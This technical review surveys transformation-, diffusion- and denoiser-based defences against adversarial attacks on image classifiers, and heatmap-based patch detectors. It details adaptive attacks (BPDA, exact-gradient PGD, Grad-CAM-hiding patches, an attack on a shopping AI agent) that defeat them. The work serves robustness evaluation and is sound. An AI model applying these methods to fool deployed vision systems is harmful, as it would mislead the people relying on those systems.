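*Enhancing Transformation-Based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier* (Kou, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested Pixel Deflection on CIFAR-10 with and without an ordinary class activation map, and found no benefit from the map. Under FGSM, recovery was 36.40% with the map and 36.35% without it. Under repeated FGSM, the figures were 51.59% and 51.66%. With or without the map, the network correctly classified about 76% of clean images after the defence altered them, down from 100% before.

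Kou and colleagues suggest that the map may help more on large pictures, which have many more background pixels. They also swapped a larger share of the pixels than Prakash and colleagues did: 60 to 80 of the 1,024 in each image, or 6% to 8%, compared with about 0.1%.

### The attack that broke it

Prakash and colleagues made their cleaning step non-differentiable because an attacker can take gradients through a differentiable one. Athalye and Carlini got around this with BPDA (Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation), which computes gradients through a smooth approximation of the step. The pixel-swapping step is easy to approximate because it leaves about 99.9% of the pixels unchanged.

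They attacked the released code with PGD at a budget of 4/255, a tighter limit than the one in the original paper, and accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0%. They also ran a targeted attack, counting a success only if the defended network returned the chosen wrong label in at least nine of ten runs. This attack succeeded 97% of the time, so the random choice of pixels gave almost no protection.

This result also undermines the reasoning behind the map. Earlier attacks ignored the object's position because they had no reason to consider it. An attacker who knows the defence can rely on changes to the object, because the map makes swaps rare there and a per-pixel budget allows changes as large there as anywhere else.

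A query-based test could easily have missed the weakness. Kou and colleagues ran Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels, against Pixel Deflection with voting on CIFAR-10. The attack needed much larger changes to the image than it did against the undefended network.

### Diffusion purifiers that target the highlighted region

Later purifiers replaced pixel swaps with diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove Gaussian noise from images. The purifier first adds noise to the attacked image $x'$:

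$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. Ideally, the added noise masks the adversarial change, and the model restores an ordinary picture of the same object.

Choosing $t$ is difficult because too little noise leaves the attack in place and too much destroys the object. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows this for DiffPure, the original method, which uses one noise level for the whole image. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 40.63% at $t = 0.2$, 48.24% at 0.3 and 41.67% at 0.4. Accuracy on clean images fell from 73.96% to 61.71% over the same range.

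Pei and colleagues use two noise levels and let a heatmap decide where each applies. Their map is not a CAM. For each block $m$ of the classifier, it combines the absolute values of all the channels $A_{m,k}$ at each position:

$$G_m = \Big(\sum_k |A_{m,k}|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

There are no class weights, so the map shows where the network responds strongly, whatever the class. This avoids the problem of the wrong top class. The method enlarges each map to the size of the image, applies a softmax over the positions and keeps those above a threshold. A pixel belongs to the final mask $\mathcal{M}$ if any block's map selects it. The noisy image is then

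$$x_{\text{mixed}} = \mathcal{M}\odot x_{t_l} + (1-\mathcal{M})\odot x_{t_s},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. On ImageNet the higher level $t_l$ is 0.4 and the lower level $t_s$ is 0.2.

A diffusion model normally works with the same noise level across the whole image, so the cleaning has two stages. In the first, the model inpaints the masked region, generating its pixels as the noise level falls from $t_l$ to $t_s$. Outside the mask, it uses the input image with fresh noise at the current level. (One equation in the paper swaps the two regions, but the text describes this version.) Once the whole image is at $t_s$, the second stage removes the remaining noise by ordinary denoising. The classifier then averages its outputs over several purified copies.

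Pei and colleagues argue that the pixels the classifier responds to most need the most cleaning, because adversarial changes do the most harm there. Prakash and colleagues wanted to protect the same pixels because they carry the evidence for the correct class. Both arguments are plausible, so cleaning may do the most damage in the same region where it removes most of the attack.

### How well diffusion purification holds up

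*Divide and Conquer* evaluates its defence much more seriously than the original Pixel Deflection paper did. Pei and colleagues attacked the defended system on 512 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255. At each attack step, they averaged the gradient over 20 random runs of the purifier, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). With a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, robust accuracy was 86.72% under BPDA, 80.45% under AutoAttack and 59.38% under 200 steps of PGD.

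A defence is at most as robust as its worst result, so the relevant figure for this method is 59.38%. Pei and colleagues report that their method beats most adversarially trained networks by a wide margin, and under AutoAttack alone it does. But their comparison includes three adversarially trained networks of the same architecture, and the worst results for these, also under AutoAttack, were all higher than 59.38%, ranging from 61.04% to 63.38%.

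On ImageNet, the method reached 60.06% accuracy under PGD, nearly 12 points above DiffPure's best result. The mask may not explain that gain, because the method also averages over purified copies. The ablations vary the mask's threshold, the noise levels and the blocks that feed the mask, but they do not compare the full method with and without a mask at the same overall noise level.

The PGD result may also be too high. Computing exact gradients through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory. Pei and colleagues shortened their process to make this practical, cutting memory use for one CIFAR-10 image from 27.4 to 3.4 gigabytes. But their white-box attacks still used gradients from a surrogate that approximates the denoising process. They followed the recommendations of Lee and Kim (2023), whose *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* had questioned the gradients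 used in earlier tests. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another diffusion purifier, argues that the surrogate still does not give the full gradient.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, wrote software for computing exact gradients and reported faults in all the earlier implementations. One fault was a rounding error that could give the denoising network different time steps on the forward and backward passes. They also changed what counts as a successful attack. A purifier with fresh noise on each run may clean an attacked image successfully once and fail the next time. Suppose it fails on 10% of runs. A test with one run will usually count the image as safe, but an attacker who can submit it ten times succeeds with probability

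$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) raised the same objection to single-run tests in *DiffHammer*. Kassis and colleagues therefore report two figures. The stricter one counts an image as robust only if all ten purified copies get the right label, and the other takes a majority vote. The results below are for DiffPure on 256 CIFAR-10 images, with a WideResNet-70-16 and a budget of 8/255.

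| Gradients used by the attack | All ten copies correct | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| Exact | 17.19% | 39.45% |

The gap between the two rows is a reason to discount high BPDA scores for diffusion purifiers, including the 86.72% for *Divide and Conquer*. Kassis and colleagues argue that the low scores arise because exact gradients let the attacker steer the diffusion model, which is also a neural network, into producing an image that the classifier gets wrong.

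*DiffBreak* then tests smooth changes that spread across neighbouring pixels, because added noise does not easily hide them. This attack limits a measure of visible difference rather than the change to each pixel. Even with voting, it reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. The paper's main experiments do not cover *Divide and Conquer*, but they include MimicDiffusion, a variant whose published robust accuracy of 92.67% fell to 25.78% under majority vote once the attack used correct gradients.

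Some newer purifiers, which do not use heatmaps, have much better reported results. They adjust the image over many optimisation steps, guided by a diffusion model. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) repeated the smooth attack on CIFAR-10, using only 64 images over three trials. A version of DiffPure scored 0.0%, while their own method, which in this test also used a learned model of adversarial changes, scored 90.10%. Without the learned model, a version of their method scored 88.27% under PGD with approximate gradients, and 71.09% on 128 images under AutoAttack with gradients through the whole process. Wesego and Rooshenas warn that attacks which omit part of the gradient can severely inflate results for this kind of purifier.

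### Does the mask matter?

Several later methods still adjust the noise but don't use a heatmap. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, choose one noise level for each image, with less noise for images that seem cleaner. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MANI-Pure*, set the noise according to the strength of the image's frequency bands, because they found that adversarial changes were concentrated in fine detail. They report 92.19% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but ran their PGD and BPDA attacks for only 10 steps. In the same tests DiffPure scored about 85%, more than twice what Kassis and colleagues measured for it with majority voting, though they used a different classifier.

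*AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses the attention weights of a masked autoencoder, a transformer trained to fill in hidden patches of an image. These weights shift when an image is attacked, and the method aims to change the image until they match the clean image's weights. The purifier doesn't have the clean image, so it minimises the autoencoder's reconstruction error instead. The evaluation used 100 AutoAttack examples from each dataset, which is too few to establish small differences between methods.

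Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) test the mask most directly in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. They put *Divide and Conquer* in front of an AI agent that looks at a web-shop page and picks one of five products. The attacker knew the agent's model but not the purifier, and could change the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, which is visible. On 60 attacked pages, the agent's robust accuracy was 85.0% with a fast version of *Divide and Conquer*. Among simple transformations such as JPEG compression and added noise, the best one that did no more harm to performance on clean pages reached 40.0%.

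The benefit came from the overall noise level, and the mask added nothing. On a separate set of pages, a statistical test confirmed that robust accuracy with and without the mask differed by less than 5 percentage points. Estimating the noise level separately for each image, as Sun and colleagues propose, did not help either.

This was a static attack on an agent, and the mask came from the agent's own vision network, so the results could differ for an image classifier. But the entire perturbation was on one product photo. That should have suited a method that concentrates its noise in one region, provided the heatmap highlighted the right region.

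## Can a denoiser learn to restore class activation features?

Pixel Deflection and *Divide and Conquer* use a heatmap to decide where to clean an image. Zhou and colleagues instead train a denoiser to restore the class activation features from which the heatmap is computed. Their class activation feature based denoiser (CAFD) is a neural network, placed in front of a classifier, that learns to turn an attacked image into one whose features match those of the clean image. CAFD works well against static attacks but fails almost completely when the attacker takes gradients through it.

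### Why small leftovers matter

CAFD builds on HGD, an earlier denoiser that Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. They first put an ordinary denoiser, trained to match the clean image pixel by pixel, in front of InceptionV3 on ImageNet. Under static attacks with a budget of 16/255, it cut the average pixel difference from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy did not improve. It was 14.4% without the denoiser and 13.8% with it.

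To find out why, Liao and colleagues measured how much the remaining change disturbed each layer of the classifier:

$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(\hat x) - f_l(x)\|_1}{\|f_l(x)\|_1},$$

where $f_l$ is the output of layer $l$, $x$ is the clean image and $\hat x$ is the denoised one. On average over 30 images, the relative error grew from layer to layer. At the top it was close to the error without any denoiser, and much larger than the error caused by random noise. They call this the error amplification effect.

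A pixel loss can favour a denoiser that leaves the class score wrong over one that corrects it. Suppose a picture has two pixels and the class score is $S = 10x_1$, so the second pixel has no influence. An attack changes the pixels by 0.1 and 0.3. One denoiser removes the second change and leaves the first, which cuts the total pixel error from 0.4 to 0.1 but leaves the score wrong by 1. Another removes the first change and raises the second to 0.5, which corrects the score but increases the total pixel error from 0.4 to 0.5.

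HGD therefore compares the images inside the classifier:

$$L = \|f_l(\hat x) - f_l(x)\|_1 .$$

The layer $l$ can be the last convolutional layer or the class scores before the softmax. With the class scores, accuracy on the same attacked images rose to 69.2%, and accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.7% to 76.2%. The denoised images contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones, as in the example. An HGD system came first among 107 teams in a 2017 defence competition.

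Liao and colleagues concede in a footnote that their "white-box" attacks were oblivious, meaning static. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) attacked HGD directly in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* and reduced its accuracy from 75% to 0% at a budget of 2/255. Athalye and Carlini also reduced it to 0%.

### How CAFD learns

CAFD uses the same type of network as HGD, one that estimates the adversarial noise and subtracts it from the image. Zhou and colleagues changed the training examples and the loss.

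They take the class activation features from a VGG-19 classifier that stays fixed throughout. With $f^k$ for its last convolutional channels and $w^k$ for the predicted class's weights, the features are

$$\phi^k = f^k w^k, \qquad \Phi_x = (\phi^1, \dots, \phi^K).$$

The training attack looks for the image $\tilde x$ whose features are furthest from the clean ones:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\ \|\Phi_x - \Phi_{\tilde x}\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\tilde x - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

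The search works like PGD but uses this distance instead of the classification loss, so it needs no labels. As printed, the algorithm starts from the clean image, where the distance is zero and the gradient gives no direction, so a working version needs a small random start.

One training step, at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, runs as follows:

1. Pass a clean image $x$ through VGG-19 and record its features.
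2. Run the attack on VGG-19 to obtain $\tilde x$.
3. Pass $\tilde x$ through the denoiser $C$, then pass the restored image $C(\tilde x)$ through VGG-19. The feature loss $L_{\text{caf}}$ is the distance between the restored features and the clean ones.
4. Show the clean and restored images to a discriminator $D$, a second network that learns to tell them apart. The denoiser gets a penalty $L_{\text{adv}}$ when its output looks less real than the clean images.
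5. Update the denoiser to reduce $\lambda_1 L_{\text{caf}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{adv}}$, and update the discriminator to separate the two kinds of image better.

The discriminator judges each image relative to the average of the other kind. With $\sigma$ as the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and a bar for an average over images, the denoiser's penalty is

$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\log \sigma\big(D(C(\tilde x)) - \overline{D(x)}\big) - \log\big(1 - \sigma(D(x) - \overline{D(C(\tilde x))})\big).$$

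Its purpose is to restore fine texture. On CIFAR-10 its weight $\lambda_2$ is 0.005, while the weight of the feature loss is 1,000.

Zhou and colleagues call this adversarial training, but it lacks a central part of the method described earlier, because the examples do not adapt to the denoiser's weaknesses. The attack in step 2 depends only on VGG-19, which never changes, and their released code generates the training attacks in advance and saves them to disk.

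### Results by what the attacker knows

The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-19 classifier. Attacks with a per-pixel limit have a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy is 100% minus the error rate.

| Attacker's knowledge | Attack | CAFD | HGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 8.90% | 7.64% |
| The classifier only | Static PGD | 12.79% | 46.87% |
| The classifier only | Static AutoAttack | 11.80% | 45.73% |
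| The classifier and the type of denoiser | PGD on a similar system the attacker trained | 56.76% | 65.03% |
| Everything, with approximate gradients | PGD with BPDA, 20 steps | 51.25% | 85.04% |
| Everything, with exact gradients | PGD on denoiser and classifier together | 95.18% | 98.13% |

In the last two rows, HGD is a version trained on PGD examples.

Static AutoAttack raises CAFD's error rate only about three percentage points above its rate on clean images. But an attacker who trains a similar denoiser, without seeing the real one, causes errors on more than half of the images, so keeping the denoiser's weights secret gives only partial protection.

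The BPDA result is a poor guide to CAFD's robustness. CAFD is an ordinary differentiable network, so an approximate gradient discards information the attacker could use. The error was also still rising with more attack steps, from 47.74% at 10 steps to 51.25% at 20. With exact gradients, the defended classifier got 4.82% of the images right, which is worse than random guessing among ten classes.

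The paper's abstract reports better robustness "especially against unseen adversarial attacks and adaptive attacks". This is true relative to older denoisers, with a large gap under BPDA. But in discussing the white-box test, Zhou and colleagues write that the defences' "protection capabilities are destroyed under this scenario" and leave the problem to future work. The preprint's conclusion claims protection only against "partial adaptive attacks", and the published conclusion does not mention adaptive attacks among the successes. There appears to be no independent test of CAFD, so the best available estimate of its white-box robustness is the 4.82% from its own paper, which a stronger attack could only lower.

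### The comparison with adversarial training

Zhou and colleagues also compare CAFD with an adversarially trained network, whose error under AutoAttack was 30.61%, versus 11.80% for CAFD. They do not state whether AutoAttack targeted the adversarially trained network directly, but several details suggest that it did not.

The preprint says the attacks in this comparison were made "against the VGG-19 target model". The released code creates and saves the test images before running the denoiser on them, so the test of CAFD was certainly static. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's error rate was slightly lower under AutoAttack than the 31.77% under PGD. A direct attack should usually give the opposite order, because AutoAttack is the stronger test. This suggests that the adversarially trained network was not attacked directly either, but the results on SVHN, a set of house-number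 photographs, weaken that evidence because they followed the usual order.

An error of 30.61% means a robust accuracy of 69.39%, which is implausibly high for a VGG-19 under direct attack. Li and colleagues measured 45.87% for an adversarially trained wide ResNet under 20 steps of PGD, and Uesato and colleagues measured 47% for another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, by Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), lists adversarially trained networks up to the much larger WideResNet-70-16, the best of which reached 66.60% under AutoAttack.

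Both defences were therefore probably tested on adversarial images computed on the undefended VGG-19. The comparison is fair in one sense, but it only measures resistance to an attacker who ignores both defences. Under direct attack the ranking reverses, with CAFD keeping less than 5% accuracy and the adversarially trained networks above keeping between 45% and 67%.

Uesato and colleagues explain that a static test can make a defended system look robust simply because the attack targets the original classifier, whose weaknesses are different.

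The comparison with older denoisers has a different problem, because Zhou and colleagues trained those on the Carlini-Wagner attack, which limits the Euclidean length of the change. They trained CAFD on an attack with the same per-pixel limit as the PGD and AutoAttack attacks used in the test. In an appendix, they repeat the comparison with older defences trained on PGD and report that their own training attack generalises better to unseen attacks.

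Even in static tests, however, CAFD generalised unevenly. On SVHN, its error was 58.57% under TI-DIM, an attack designed to transfer between networks, compared with 40.10% for adversarial training. Under FWA, which limits how far brightness moves across the image rather than how much each pixel value changes, CAFD's error was 58.07% and adversarial training's was 45.26%.

### What the feature loss adds

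Zhou and colleagues tested versions of the method with parts removed, using static attacks on CIFAR-10. Removing the discriminator lowered accuracy slightly, while removing the feature loss lowered it greatly. Replacing the feature loss with a pixel loss also gave much less protection. Like the HGD experiments, these results suggest that a denoiser should restore what the classifier computes, not just how the picture looks.

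It does not show that *class activation* features are the right thing to restore. Zhou and colleagues trained two versions of the denoiser with different feature losses. One matches the weighted features $\Phi$ directly. The other separates the unweighted channels $F$ from the class weights $W$:

$$L_{\text{caf}} = \|F_x - F_{C(\tilde x)}\|_2 + \|W_x - W_{C(\tilde x)}\|_2 .$$

The version with separate terms, which produced the results above, did better than the one that matched $\Phi$ in every test in the main comparison. Under static AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, its error was 11.80%, compared with 14.27% for the other version.

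But the second term in this formula gives the denoiser almost no training signal, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The class weights are fixed numbers inside the classifier, so $W$ changes only when the predicted class changes. Suppose one channel has a weight of 2 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". If the classifier labels the clean image a cat and the restored image a dog, that channel contributes a weight difference of 3. A slight improvement to the restored image leaves the difference at 3 until the label flips back to "cat", when it drops to 0.

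Only the distance between ordinary features remains, which is nearly the same loss that HGD can use at its last convolutional layer. The better version of CAFD therefore gains little from the weighting that makes a class activation map class-specific. Its advantage over HGD more likely comes mainly from the training attack and partly from the discriminator.

The denoiser also transferred to classifiers not used in its training. When Zhou and colleagues placed the denoiser trained with VGG-19 in front of other networks, the error under AutoAttack fell from 100% to 16.25% for ResNet-50 and to 17.23% for a wide ResNet. HGD likewise transferred from InceptionV3 to a ResNet, and to 250 ImageNet classes missing from its training data. A defender could therefore reuse one denoiser for several classifiers, but these tests were static too.

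### Why the denoiser gives way

To an attacker with exact gradients, a denoiser followed by a classifier is just one deeper network. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(C(x)), y\big) = J_C(x)^\top\, \nabla_z L\big(f(z), y\big)\,\big|_{z = C(x)},$$

where $J_C$ is the matrix of derivatives of the denoiser's output with respect to its input. PGD needs no modification to use this gradient.

The classifier at the end has no robustness of its own, so the denoiser would have to remove nearly every harmful change within the budget. It subtracts estimated noise, so $C(x) = x - N(x)$, and a small change $\delta$ to the input alters the output by about

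$$\delta - J_N(x)\,\delta .$$

The denoiser protects the classifier only if $J_N\delta$ is close to $\delta$ in every direction that could harm the classifier. Training on attacks against VGG-19 covers only some of those directions.

A denoiser can even create weaknesses that the classifier did not have. Take a clean image with two pixels, both at 0, and a classifier whose score for the wrong class is $z_1 + z_2$. The best static attack raises both pixels by $\varepsilon$ and the score by $2\varepsilon$. Now add a denoiser that has learned from this attack that both pixels always change together. It estimates the noise from the first pixel and subtracts it from both:

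$$C(x_1, x_2) = (0,\ x_2 - x_1).$$

It removes the static attack completely. But an attacker who knows the denoiser can lower the first pixel by $\varepsilon$ and raise the second by $\varepsilon$. These changes cancel out on the bare classifier. After denoising, the image is $(0, 2\varepsilon)$ and the score has risen by $2\varepsilon$, as much as under the original attack.

The same thing happens in real networks. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which has the same first author as the CAFD paper, measured it by attacking denoisers and classifiers together on CIFAR-10. Denoising more than doubled the average distance between the attacked images and the clean ones, from 7.51 to 18.68.

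They also put existing denoisers in front of a ResNet-18 that was already adversarially trained. The network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.10% on its own. It fell to 17.36% with HGD in front, and two other denoisers did about as badly.

### Training against attacks on the whole system

The obvious remedy is to train the denoiser on attacks that pass through it. When Zhou and colleagues retrained HGD and another denoiser this way, both became more robust, but they still made the adversarially trained classifier worse than it was alone. Although the denoisers had learned to remove noise, attacks could still manipulate them.

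Their joint method, JATP, therefore changes the loss as well. Each training step first attacks the whole system, altering the image to disturb the features in one of the system's internal layers as much as possible. It then updates the denoiser to reduce the classification loss, the disturbance to the features and the pixel distance from the clean image. Although the method is called "joint", the standard version updates only the denoiser. The classifier is adversarially trained in advance and stays fixed.

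JATP repaired nearly all the damage but added no robustness. Under adaptive AutoAttack, the system scored 43.25%, slightly below the 44.10% of the classifier alone. On three other adversarially trained classifiers, the denoiser raised clean accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points and lowered robust accuracy under PGD by 1.6 to 1.8 points. Zhou and colleagues also trained the denoiser and a classifier together, then used that denoiser with the same three classifiers. Robust accuracy under PGD stayed within one point of each classifier's accuracy without it. In all these systems, the robustness came from the classifier. The experiments did not include CAFD.

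AToP has stronger results with a fixed classifier. It adds noise to the image, covers random patches, and fills them in with a generative network. Repeating this with four sets of patches replaces every pixel. Lin and colleagues fine-tune the generative network on adversarial examples, using its original loss plus the classifier's loss on the restored image. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, fine-tuning raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.73% to 59.18% for one generative network and from 59.57% to 72.85% for another.

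Those gains are good evidence that a purifier should train on attacks that pass through it to the classifier. The absolute scores are less certain because AToP is random. AutoAttack can overstate the robustness of random defences even when it averages over several runs, as it did for *Divide and Conquer*. *ADBM* applies a similar idea to diffusion models by training the purifier on noise chosen to make a fixed classifier fail after purification.

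*Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024) goes further by using a single network to classify and denoise images. The network resisted PGD better than an ordinary classifier, but less well than an earlier model that also learned to represent images and their classes together.

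## Can heatmaps or attention weights stop a visible patch?

The attacks on denoisers spread a small change over every pixel, which leaves no single place to look for it. A patch attack, which is confined to one small region, seems much easier to expose. The attacked picture is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p,$$

where $m$ is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and $p$ is the patch. These few pixels have to outweigh everything else in the picture, so a heatmap should light up where they are, and the defender can cover that spot. This works well against patches made for an undefended network. It works much less well once the attacker takes the heatmap into account.

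### Finding the patch and covering it

Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, treated the patch as a watermark and tried to remove it in four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for the predicted class with guided backpropagation, a version of the input gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.
2. Mark the pixels whose score passes a threshold.
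3. Grow and shrink the marked areas to tidy them up, then drop any area below a minimum size.
4. Black out what is left and classify the picture again.

On VGG-19, the defence recovered the correct label for 98.0% of successful targeted attacks when the patch covered 2% of an ImageNet picture, but only 67.2% when it covered 10% and 15.3% when it covered 25%. Difficulty finding the patch probably explains much of this drop, because recovery at 25% coverage rose to 68.5% when Hayes gave the defence the patch's true location and filled the hole from the surrounding pixels.

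In a clean image, the brightest region of the heatmap is often the object, so the defence erases it. VGG-19's accuracy on clean images fell from 74.2% to 65.4%. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), which presents a rival method, makes the same criticism and reports a larger drop of 22.8%.

Weak attacks were harder to remove than strong ones. When an untargeted attack stopped at the first wrong label, the defence's recovery rate was only 63.0% for a patch covering 2% of the picture. Such a patch gives the wrong class only a narrow lead, so it leaves a fainter trace on the map. A patch only has to change which class comes first, so it can succeed without dominating the picture.

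*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) added a check for whether a bright region is a patch or an ordinary object. It is designed to stop universal patches, which an attacker makes once and can use on almost any picture. It draws a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted class and keeps everything above 15% of the maximum. It also looks for two other classes in segments of the image and subtracts their heatmaps to narrow the candidate regions.

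SentiNet then pastes each candidate region onto 100 ordinary images. A universal patch will give most of them the label it gave the original, while a piece of an ordinary object usually won't. But a large region could change the labels just by covering the objects in those images, so SentiNet repeats the test with the region filled with noise. It flags the original image when the two results together fall outside the range for clean images.

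When the patch covered about a quarter of the image, SentiNet detected 333 of the 338 attacks that fooled VGG-16 and raised false alarms on 4.8% of clean images. Chou and colleagues also filmed a banana next to a printed patch. SentiNet flagged 93.7% of the frames with the patch and 9.8% of the frames without it.

*Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2021) combines the paste test with a repair step. Its map is SmoothGrad, the average input gradient over several noisy copies of the image. The defence blurs this map so that a dense cluster outranks a single bright pixel, then draws a box around the peak, covering about 20% of the picture. It copies the contents of the box into the least important region of two other images, where they are unlikely to hide the main object. If both images take on the original image's label, a generative network repaints some or all of the box in the original,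 and the classifier labels the repaired image. If the label doesn't change, the defence treats the alarm as false.

When Jujutsu repainted the whole box, it detected 96.89% of attacks with patches covering 5% to 7% of an ImageNet picture and gave the correct label for 77.47%. It wrongly flagged 1.74% of clean images. The 77.47% can exceed the network's clean accuracy of 74.17% because the paper counts only images that the network originally got right as adversarial examples. SentiNet detected 73.04% of attacks in the same tests, compared with 98.5% in its own paper. Chen and colleagues suggest that when SentiNet subtracts the other classes' heatmaps, it sometimes removes the patch as well. The patches were also much smaller than those in the original SentiNet tests, and the network was different.

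### Patches made with the defence in mind

Hayes considered an attacker who knows the method. If the patch becomes too prominent, the defence blacks it out, and the attacker seems to get no more information about how to improve it. Hayes therefore concluded that the defence holds as long as the attacker must stay inside a small region. Scattering the changed pixels over the whole picture, which is no longer a patch attack, did defeat the defence. With 2% of the pixels changed this way, recovery fell from 98.0% to 4.6%.

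Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, defeated the method by changing only pixels inside the patch. They used BPDA, treating the blacking-out step as the identity when computing gradients. The gradient at the blacked-out picture still has values at the covered pixels, and the attacker can use them to keep improving the patch.

Chiang and colleagues also attacked local gradient smoothing, which detects sharp changes between neighbouring pixels instead of using a classifier's heatmap. Such changes are common inside patches, so the defence multiplies each pixel by $1 - \lambda g$, where $g$ measures the local sharpness and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the smoothing. They took gradients through that multiplication directly. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet when the attacker could place patches only in the corners.

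| Patch size in pixels | Hayes's method, static attack | Hayes's method, adaptive attack | Gradient smoothing, static attack | Gradient smoothing, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 × 42 | 56% | 13% | 78% | 14% |
| 52 × 52 | 49% | 8% | 75% | 5% |
| 60 × 60 | 45% | 5% | 71% | 3% |

The static results roughly match those in the original papers, so errors in reimplementing the defences are unlikely to explain the collapse. An attacker who could place the patch anywhere would do at least as well.

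BPDA gets past one particular cleaning step. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, went after the heatmap itself. Earlier sections described attacks that keep a heatmap in place by changing the whole image. Here the attacker may change only the patch, and searches for one that minimises

$$L(f(x'), t) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\, \hat G^{\,t}_{ij}(x') .$$

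The first term pushes the picture towards the target class $t$. In the second, $\hat G^{\,t}$ is the Grad-CAM map for that class, scaled to total 1, so summing it over the patch gives the share of the map that falls there. The attack was run on VGG-19 with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using a 64 × 64 pixel patch in the top left corner.

| Measure | Ordinary patch | Patch that hides from Grad-CAM |
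|---|---|---|
| Targeted attack: images given the target label | 99.98% | 77.88% |
| Targeted attack: share of heatmap inside the patch | 76.26% | 6.80% |
| Untargeted attack: images keeping their original label | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Untargeted attack: share of heatmap inside the patch | 50.87% | 2.61% |

The patch covers 8.2% of the image, so a uniform heatmap would place 8.2% of its total there. Grad-CAM placed less than that on both hidden patches. Hiding the patch from the heatmap lowered the targeted attack's success rate by about 22 percentage points but did not lower the untargeted attack's. Only the patch's pixels changed, so the cause of the error must be inside the patch, yet Grad-CAM highlighted other areas. The attack also worked on a network trained specifically to produce accurate heatmaps.

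Chou and colleagues got a much more reassuring result when they tried to hide universal patches from SentiNet. They varied the balance between fooling the classifier and shrinking the heatmap, and even at the best balance a patch did both only about 10% of the time. They conclude that an attacker can't suppress what Grad-CAM picks up without weakening the patch. The untargeted results in the table contradict this as a general rule, but it may still hold for patches that have to work on every picture, which are harder to make than patches fitted to one.

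Chen and colleagues make a similar argument for Jujutsu. When they tried to lower the saliency inside a universal patch, the attack's average success rate fell from 99% to 4.9%. But computing the saliency map at every step made the attack slow. Training a patch for one dataset took about 18 days, even though they used 200 images instead of the usual 2,000 and averaged the map over 5 noisy copies instead of 50. An attacker with more resources might do considerably better.

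A second attack targeted the repair step. It succeeded 48% of the time on average when the defence repainted half of the box, and 22% when it repainted the whole box. That is a large improvement over no defence, but well short of the detection rates above 95% in the static tests.

Both systems also depend on the patch working in other pictures. A patch made for a single photograph may not work in any other, so the paste test may miss it. Chou and colleagues leave such patches to future work. An untargeted patch causes a similar problem for Jujutsu, because it may push each picture towards a different wrong label. Chen and colleagues tried skipping the paste test for these attacks and repairing every picture, with "very limited success".

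### When a small patch leaves no trace

A patch can also fail to stand out on a heatmap when the attacker does not try to hide it. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) attacked images with a 16 × 16 pixel patch covering 0.5% of the picture, then examined plain input-gradient maps. In a ResNet-50, the brightest pixel of the map for the wrong class fell inside the patch in only 0.25% of cases, less often than chance. The patch held 0.55% of the map's total, about its share of the area.

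SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM might do better on the same pictures. But SentiNet and Jujutsu succeeded against patches at least ten times larger. Grad-CAM also tended to miss the inconspicuous IAP patches mentioned earlier.

The patch was easier to see in DeiT-small, a vision transformer of similar size that Gu and colleagues compared with the ResNet. The brightest pixel fell inside the patch in 9.63% of cases. DeiT-small was also easier to fool, with one patch changing the label of 61.5% of the images that both networks had classified correctly, compared with 30.6% for the ResNet. But it handled ordinary damage such as blur or noise better. When 96 of the 196 squares in the picture were damaged, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4% of images and the ResNet 18.2%.

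Gu and colleagues attribute both results to self-attention. The transformer can give little weight to a blurred square and rely on the rest of the picture, but an attacker can make it give far too much weight to one square.

### How a patch captures a transformer's attention

This section calls the transformer's image squares "tiles" to distinguish them from adversarial patches. Each tile has a query and a key, which set the attention weights, and a value, which it passes to the other tiles in proportion to those weights. An adversarial patch that covers one tile controls that tile's key and value.

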